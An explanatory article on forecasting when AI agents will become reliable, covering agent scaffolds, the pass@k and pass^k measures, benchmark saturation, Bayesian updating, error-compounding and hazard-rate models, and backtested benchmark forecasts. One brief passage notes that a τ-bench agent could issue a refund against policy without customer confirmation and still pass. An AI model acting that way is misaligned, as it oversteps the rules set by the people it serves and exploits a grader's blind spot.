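# Forecasting whether AI agents will become reliable: what benchmarks, scaffolds and past predictions show

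## Language-model agents, their scores and how a forecast is updated

A language model is a program trained to continue text. On its own, it produces an answer and stops. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can work toward a goal over many steps. For example, it can edit a file, check the result and continue. The first widely known agents, such as AutoGPT in 2023, mostly failed at long tasks. Current agents do far better, but they still sometimes fail at a task they completed an hour earlier.

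Anyone deciding which tasks to give an agent would like to know when agents will become reliable. People try to forecast this from test scores and from how those scores change as new models come out. To do this, they need to know what the scores measure, and they need a rule for how much a new score should change their forecast.

### One coding task, followed through the loop

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing by the AI developer Anthropic, includes the example of a website whose login page lets people in when the password field is empty. A user asks an agent to fix it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how such a request moves through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

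The software around the model, called the scaffold (or harness), first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text naming a command. The model can't execute the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. To fix a login bug, for example, the model might issue a command to open the login code, then one to run the existing tests, then one to edit the code. When the scaffold runs the tests again, one might fail because the edit rejects an empty password but not a missing one. The scaffold adds that failure to the prompt, the model issues a second edit, and the tests pass. The loop ends when the model replies without a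 tool call. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* traces much the same sequence for a bug in a login module, with a further round to satisfy an automatic style checker.

At each step of the loop, the model works only from the prompt. If it misreads the code at step two, that mistake is still in the prompt at step ten. The prompt also keeps growing, and every model has a limit on how much text it can take in. Bolin explains that Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. The shorter version can omit a detail that matters later. Such choices are part of the scaffold, so a test score always reflects both the model and the scaffold.

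### What a score counts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the success rate is the share of attempts that meet the rule. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Anthropic reports that success rates on this benchmark rose from 40% to over 80% within a year.

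Automatic scoring is cheap and repeatable, but it applies its criteria literally, so it can fail a good solution or pass a bad one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, scores an agent mainly by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who created the benchmark, point out that an agent could issue a refund without the customer's confirmation, against policy, and still pass.

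A 75% success rate can mean quite different things, depending on how repeated attempts at a task are counted. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt independently has a 75% chance of success, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. Pass@k suits work where a test can identify a successful attempt. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where the agent can't make several attempts and keep the best one.

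A second agent might solve three quarters of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. Its success rate is also 75%, but so are its pass@3 and its pass^3. This agent is much easier to use because users can learn which tasks to give it. Real agents fall in between. In the original τ-bench tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on every one of eight attempts. If every task had had the same 61% chance of being solved, the second figure would have been about 2%.

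That is why researchers compute both measures for each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate gives 51%, which is too high on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k gives too low a figure. Neither measure can be estimated for k above one from a single run per task, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers report only first-attempt success, too often from one run.

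Reliability takes in more than repeated success. It means how consistently an agent succeeds across repeated runs and small changes, and how predictable and limited its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering and divide it into four parts:

- consistency from run to run
- robustness to reworded instructions and faulty tools
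- predictability, meaning whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, in the narrow sense of how much damage a failure does

They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when left alone. In their tests, reliability rose much less than accuracy did.

### New models and worn-out tests

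Forecasters mostly compare one model generation with the next. A generation is a new model, or family of models, that a developer releases to replace its previous one, as GPT-5 replaced GPT-4. The term is imprecise, and becomes more so as the time between releases shrinks.

Benchmarks stay useful for only a few generations of models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, had a best score of 43.9% when it came out in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Scores then had little room to rise further because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, as the journalist Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in nearly half of 60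 benchmarks. They use "stagnation" for cases where the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum. The distinction matters to forecasters because scores on a stagnated benchmark can rise again when a new kind of model arrives, while flat scores on a saturated one are no evidence about progress.

The time horizon is one measure without a fixed top score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, defines it as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take to do the task.

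### Questions that can be settled

The forecast "Agents will mostly work by 2027" is too vague to be proved wrong. It doesn't specify which agents, what work, or how often they must succeed, so an optimist could point to coding and a sceptic to refunds, and both could claim to be right.

A milestone can be forecast once it has a measure, a threshold, a date and a resolution rule. The resolution rule states in advance who decides the answer, from what evidence, and what happens in awkward cases. A better question than "Will agents become reliable?" would be whether, by 31 December 2027, a publicly available model will complete at least 80% of τ-bench's retail tasks in all eight of eight attempts, according to results that the benchmark's maintainers publish.

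The rule for settling the forecast also has to name the version of the benchmark, since a corrected version is a different test. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. The rule also has to state whether the developer may use any scaffold and spend any amount on each attempt, and whether the answer is "no" or the question is void if nobody runs the tasks eight times. The threshold can also be badly chosen. A forecast that some model will reach 97% on MMLU is mostly a forecast of how it will score on faulty questions.

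In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by March she thought this forecast was much too low, because a new model had already been estimated at about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A testing group can respond by introducing harder tasks. Forecasters could reasonably either accept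 or reject a result on the new tasks as settling a forecast about the old ones, so they should decide which before the result comes in.

### Updating on a new generation

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 50% probability to each of two explanations of why agents fail. Hypothesis A is that agents make errors at a rate that falls as models improve. Hypothesis B is that agents lack some ability, such as noticing that a plan has stopped making sense, and that the next models will lack it too.

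Before the next generation of models appears, the forecaster writes down the probability that it will improve on multi-step tasks, which is 0.8 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true. The probability under B is not zero because some of the tasks may not need the missing ability. The new models do improve on multi-step tasks.

Picture 200 possible worlds, 100 where A holds and 100 where B does. The improvement happens in 80 of the first hundred and 30 of the second. The forecaster now knows that the actual world is one of these 110, and A holds in 80 of them, which is 73%. Bayes' rule is the general form of this count:

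P(A | improvement) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The starting odds are 1 to 1. The observation is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, times as probable under A as under B, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 2.67 to 1 in favor of A.

The strength of the evidence depends entirely on that ratio, which is a judgement. Someone who believes in B may reply that scores would probably have risen anyway, and give that a probability of 0.6 instead of the forecaster's 0.3. The probability of A then rises only to 57%. Many disputes about what a new model proves are disagreements over this number, though the people in them seldom state it. If the new generation had failed to improve, the same rule would have lowered the forecaster's probability of A to 22%, and a forecaster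 who would not have accepted that drop cannot justify the rise.

Spelling out what each view implies helps in updating a forecast. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a LessWrong post by ryan_greenblatt (2025), did this for the view that 2025 would bring very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by that August. He saw progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, but no very large jump.

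### Two benchmarks that rise together

A second multi-step benchmark then goes up too. How far this should move the forecast depends on how probable the second rise was under each hypothesis, given that the first had already happened. If one improvement in training lifted both scores, the second rise was nearly certain whichever hypothesis is true. With probabilities of 0.95 under A and 0.85 under B, the new likelihood ratio is only 1.12, and A moves from 73% to 75%. Multiplying the odds by 2.67 again, which would take A to 88%, is correct only if the second rise was independent of the first under each hypothesis.

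Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch acknowledges that some of this correlation arises because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Other methods give similar results, however. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. So when Google released Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which it led, the table provided far fewer than nineteen separate pieces of evidence.

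It is less clear why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the scores, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores. Epoch sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a smaller pattern in the data. Anthropic's Claude models, which typify this pattern, were strong for their level at agent tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

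The difference matters a great deal for a forecast of reliability. In the contingent world, gains on tasks that developers trained for need not carry over to tasks they did not anticipate. A second observation is therefore more useful if it could easily have come out differently. Epoch suggests using an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data. Repeated runs of the same tasks, or results from actual work, would also be more informative than another leaderboard.

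### Scoring the forecast

Hypothesis A will never be directly confirmed, but the milestone will resolve, so the forecaster has to turn a belief about A into a probability for the milestone. If the τ-bench milestone has a 70% chance under A and a 20% chance under B, and the forecaster gives A a 73% probability, the forecast is 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 56%.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. This forecast of 56% scores (1 − 0.56)², or 0.19, if a model reaches the milestone and 0.56², or 0.31, if none does. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score to rate agents' confidence in their own work.

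The score squares the error so that forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 56% and states 56% can expect a score of about 0.25. Stating 90% to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.36.

A single Brier score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because at a forecast probability of 56% either outcome was quite likely. The average over many questions is more informative if the questions are independent. Twenty milestones that all depend on the same trend in the same models are closer to one test of the forecaster than to twenty.

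## Why long tasks fail: the arithmetic of compounding errors

An agent may need half a dozen steps to fix a login bug but hundreds to rebuild a website, and a single bad step can spoil the result. The simplest theory of why agents fail at long tasks is that small chances of error accumulate over many steps, even if no step is hard.

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. The chance of success is then pⁿ. With a 5% chance of failure at each step, an agent completes a 15-step task 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). For the agent to complete it 90% of the time, the failure rate per step has to fall to about 0.7%. Raising success from 90% to 99%, which looks like a small gain on a chart of scores, takes a further tenfold cut in the failure rate, to 0.07%.

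### One formula, two opposite conclusions

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula to argue that language models of the current design are doomed. These models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the ones before it. His slides for a talk at MIT (LeCun, 2023) use e for the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He accepted that training can reduce e, but not that it can remove the problem.

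Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer falls to half at about 70 tokens if the per-token error rate, e, is 1%, and at about 700 if e is 0.1%. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes real systems. It applies only if e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors can't be corrected later. When LeCun repeated the argument in September 2025, his slide included the condition "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

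The same formula also supports optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for length. The number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. Going from 99% to 99.5% would barely change scores on a test of short questions, yet it doubles the length of task the model can finish. So a forecaster can't conclude from flat scores on short questions that agents have stopped improving.

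Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that its only difficulty was its length. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

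The error rate also rose as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. This was partly because the prompt grew longer. To isolate the rest of the effect, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. The more errors a model had in its history, the worse it did at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too got worse when it did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, which means adding more mistakes to a text that is already full of them.

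"Thinking" versions of Qwen3, which reason in writing before they answer, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For other models, deleting the history helped, but telling them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Thinking also let models complete much longer tasks. When the researchers put many additions into a single turn, the models that answered directly could not get past six additions. GPT-5 reached 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were constant and independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude's about one in 2,000. Few benchmarks have enough questions to distinguish those two rates.

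Sinha and colleagues tested 2025 models on an artificial task, and they say that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Still, the result counts against the strong form of LeCun's argument. GPT-5 writes one token after another, yet its errors were rare enough for it to complete thousands of steps. As LeCun says, any fixed error rate makes success unlikely once a task is long enough, but the formula does not specify whether that length is a page of text or a year of work.

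### A half-life for agents

The steps in real work vary in size, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, as METR does. He then assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error is the same in each minute of that human time, given that none has happened yet.

Under that assumption, success declines exponentially with length, like the radioactivity of a sample. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

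S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

so T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate q and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is then 32% as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 15% as long, and the 99% horizon about 1.4% as long. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

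In this model, if all the horizons grow at the same pace, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated this delay at about four years, compared with one year for the 80% horizon, using the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured by early 2025. A shorter doubling time would reduce both delays proportionally.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It might fit because long tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. Ord presented the curve as a starting assumption, and said that current agents seemed to be bad at recovering from mistakes.

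### Checking the half-life against measurements

tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The half-life model predicts 44 minutes for the second figure. That is well above the estimate but inside its 95% confidence interval, which runs from 8 to 65 minutes, so GPT-5 alone can't refute the model.

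METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that across many models, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard rate predicts about three times. People succeed on long tasks more often than a constant hazard rate predicts. Their success rate in METR's data was about 50% at an hour and a half, which would imply about 0.4% at 12 hours, but Ord noted that it was still above 20%.

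A curve with a changing hazard rate can accommodate both facts. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how machines and patients fail, adds a number k:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

When k = 1, this is the half-life model, which has a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Another researcher fitted this curve to METR's data. Ord then gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in February 2026. Every AI model had a k below 1, most were around 0.6, and newer models had no different k from older ones. For humans k was about 0.37, which gives a success rate of 22% at 12 hours, close to what METR observed.

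*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a reading that does without subtasks altogether. It treats the length of a task as a difficulty rating, much like the rating of an opponent in chess. In the simplest version the success rate is T₅₀ / (T₅₀ + t), which makes the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the three curves give these results:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Difficulty rating | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
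|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44 minutes | 34 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 7 seconds |

METR's estimate of 25 minutes at 80% lies between the last two columns, and its uncertainty covers all three. At 99%, Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. He also reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better, though he finds the Weibull more plausible before considering the data. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about two and a half years at seven months per doubling. Any date for 99% reliability derived from 50% horizons therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve.

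A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard rate overall, even if the rate within each task is constant. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of 8 hours. As task length increases from zero to half an hour, the overall success rate drops by 27%. From three and a half hours to four, it drops by only 5%, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks of that length. A falling overall hazard rate therefore doesn't mean that an individual run becomes safer as it continues, or that a supervisor can watch the first hour and then relax.

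Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's, however well measured, can't rule out a hazard rate that rises within every task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, and Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs found no evidence that the hazard rate falls. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, the results suggested a rising rate, but only under several assumptions, including that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

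Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where the 24-step task was the first half of the 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the shared steps of the longer task. When Zhao gave Qwen the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

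*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also varied task length directly, over 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric decline fit the results best, meaning that each added step multiplies the success rate by the same factor. The other eight showed a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length and then failing. So pⁿ often describes well how success falls with length. But using it to project success on long tasks from an error rate measured on short ones is risky, because the error rate can rise with length, and a model that rarely fails on short tasks may fail abruptly on longer ones.

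### Errors that agents repair

The formula also assumes that any error makes the whole task fail. But an agent that runs tests after each edit may notice its mistakes. Suppose it still errs on 5% of steps, but a check catches 90% of the errors and the agent redoes those steps. About 0.5% of steps then leave an undetected error, and success on a 15-step task rises from 46% to 92%. On a 150-step task, success is about 45%. The agent can therefore complete tasks roughly ten times longer at the same success rate, but that rate still falls exponentially with task length.

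Agents have become better at recovering from their mistakes. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs for their 2025 paper and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often than an early GPT-4 model, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback. A forecast of high reliability should therefore depend on the kind of work, since an agent has many more chances to catch an error when it writes a program with a good set of tests than when it negotiates by email.

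*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most extreme demonstration of error correction. It applies a system called MAKER to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand errors, so an unaided model has practically no chance of solving it.

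MAKER gives each move to a fresh call of a small, cheap model, gpt-4.1-mini, which receives only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system asks for the same move several times, until one answer has three more votes than any other. It throws away answers that are very long or in the wrong format, since these often come from a confused chain of reasoning. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is one rival wrong answer, the vote with a lead of k picks the right one with probability

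pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A 0.1% error rate and a lead of three give about one error in a billion moves, or a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole puzzle. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead to stay reliable. MAKER made all of its roughly one million moves without a mistake.

The result shows that systems built from token-by-token models need not fail at long tasks, but it depended on conditions that most work doesn't meet. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to work out what to do. Each step was tiny and had one right answer, which let the system count votes by exact match. If an agent had to produce many steps at a time, two attempts would seldom both be free of errors, and the computation needed for voting would grow exponentially. Consistent with this, Sinha and colleagues got only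 marginal gains from majority voting over whole answers in their addition task.

Voting also works only if errors differ from one attempt to the next. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two independent runs never got the same move wrong. But in the full puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and without the filter for suspect answers, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make the system more likely to choose it. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be broken into small enough steps. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier work. Splitting such a task into isolated steps would remove the information the agent needs.

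### Failures that cluster by task

In METR's tests, GPT-5 tended to fail on the same tasks each time. On tasks that take a skilled human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every run, only 3% of tasks would have given six identical results. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data as a whole by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs gave the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

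A forecast of high reliability has to predict more than a steady fall in the rate of random slips, which is what the half-life model extrapolates. If GPT-5 had always solved the tasks it solved only sometimes, its overall success rate would still have been about two thirds. To reach 99%, models also have to solve nearly all the tasks on which GPT-5 always failed. Some of these may need an ability that it lacked, and others may be broken.

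An agent's chance of finishing a project also depends on which tasks the project combines. GPT-5 never solved a third of METR's two-hour tasks, so a project made up of five different tasks drawn at random from a set like that would have had only a 13% chance of avoiding the unsolved ones. A project that repeats a kind of task on which the agent has always succeeded could go much better than the average score suggests. Agents can therefore become highly reliable years earlier for a company that has tested them on its own narrow set of tasks than for someone who gives them whatever comes up.

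But "always" here means six times out of six. A task with a true success rate of only 61% would still produce such a run about 5% of the time. It takes roughly 300 successes in a row to establish a 99% success rate with the same confidence. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could decide the result.

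## Extrapolating benchmark scores

Nobody has run agents on long tasks often enough to chart progress toward a 99% success rate. Forecasters therefore mostly fit a curve to the ordinary benchmark scores published with each new model and extend it.

### Why the curve is S-shaped

A straight line won't do. Scores on SWE-bench Verified roughly doubled within a year, and another year of gains at that pace would have taken them past 120%. Forecasters usually fit the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

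score = σ(ax + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is a variable that tracks progress, such as a model's release date, and the forecaster chooses a and b to fit past scores. The shape makes sense if a benchmark has a few easy tasks, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. As models steadily improve, their scores rise slowly on the easy tasks, quickly on the medium ones, and slowly again on the hardest.

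The logarithm of the odds of success rises steadily along this curve. An increase of one unit takes a model from 1% to 2.7%, from 50% to 73%, or from 97% to 98.9%, so the same improvement looks much larger in the middle of the range than at either end.

This makes a forecast from the bottom of the curve fragile, because a few lucky or unlucky tasks can move the date by years. Suppose a model solves 3 of a benchmark's 300 tasks, and a model released six months later solves 6. A curve through those two points reaches 50% about 2.8 years after the second model. If the second model had solved 9 tasks, the wait would be about a year and a half, and if it had solved 4, more than seven years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They think their method overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks were, because few models had done well on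 them.

Faulty questions like those in MMLU can keep the highest achievable score below 100%, in which case a curve with a 100% ceiling predicts gains that can't happen. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so scores spend little time on the steep part of the curve, where they are most informative.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

In 2022, some abilities seemed impossible to extrapolate. Srivastava and colleagues noticed that scores on certain tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, jumped suddenly as models grew. Wei and colleagues (2022) discussed these "emergent abilities" in more detail. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps depended heavily on the choice of metric, and that scores that jumped on one metric could rise smoothly on another.

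Benchmark scores can jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose a sum has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. As accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct sums rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, because errors compound across digits as they do across the steps of a long task. The jump matters to anyone who needs the whole sum, but a forecaster can anticipate it by tracking accuracy per digit.

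Owen (2024) later found that overall BIG-Bench performance is easier to predict from training computation than performance on individual tasks. This makes such forecasts less useful to a company that wants to know about one kind of work. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research and tried to predict scores on more practical tasks, in which agents repair software, solve hacking challenges and do machine-learning research.

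### Six ways to predict a score

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict frontier performance, meaning the best available at a given date, whereas most earlier work had predicted the performance of the average model. They started from either the release date or the amount of computation used in training. They adjusted the computation figure because developers often train small models for longer than is efficient, since small models are cheaper to run.

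Two of their methods fit an S-curve straight from the input to the benchmark score. The other four go through a measure of general ability. They draw a straight line from the input to that measure and then fit an S-curve from the measure to the score. The researchers tried two such measures:

- PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models.
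- Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The site turns these choices into ratings like those of chess players.

This two-step method helps when data are scarce. Only frontier models can be used to fit the line, but weaker models can also be used to fit the S-curve, assuming that ability translates into scores in the same way for all models.

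To compare the methods, the researchers tested them on the past. They took 38 models that had both an Elo rating and scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points (strictly, the root of the average squared error):

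| Middle step | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting scores from release date through PC-1 worked best, but the researchers based their forecasts on the second-best method, which goes from release date through Elo. They used release date because developers no longer disclose training computation for most leading models, and Elo because almost all of these models have an Elo rating, while many lack some of the scores that PC-1 requires.

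Release date predicts the scores of frontier models well, but it was the worst of the four measures when the researchers predicted the scores of all models, with an error of 14.6 points against 6.8 for PC-1. This is probably because developers keep releasing small, weak models alongside their best ones.

Pimpale and colleagues used the method to predict agents' scores most of a year ahead, but the backtest is weak evidence for such a forecast. It included few frontier models, some of its test periods lasted only two months, and none of the six tests involved an agent.

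### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

They chose the agent benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. Its scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1.

The researchers extended the trend in frontier Elo ratings to January 2026, then converted the predicted rating into a benchmark score using two S-curves. They fitted the low-elicitation curve to results from 17 models that they ran in one simple scaffold, with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages per task. For the high-elicitation curve, they added the best results from public leaderboards, where teams had tuned their prompts and tools to the benchmark or used more computation per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about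 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold but 62.2% in the best public one. For RE-Bench, the researchers had only METR's scores, which involved little elicitation, so they made a single forecast.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores on record at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
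|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high and the one for Cybench 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 and on Cybench in December 2026. Interpolating along their forecast curves gives a date of about October 2025 for a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so agents were about three months behind the forecast. For a score of 82% on Cybench, it gives a date of about the middle of 2026, so agents were about half a year ahead of it.

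The 54% forecast is harder to grade because it concerns what a model achieves in the researchers' own simple scaffold. A record set with any other scaffold doesn't test it. Both forecasts assume the same Elo rating, so the 33-point gap between them comes entirely from elicitation. The researchers estimate that agents in the simple scaffold would reach 90% almost two years after the best agents.

The forecast for RE-Bench was the least accurate. The best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, and the forecast of 0.73 anticipated less than a quarter of that rise. The researchers had expected agents to match the human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents did so within that interval, but it spans almost eight years, so that is weak evidence of accuracy. The score of 1.13 is also uncertain because it comes from one model,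 Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

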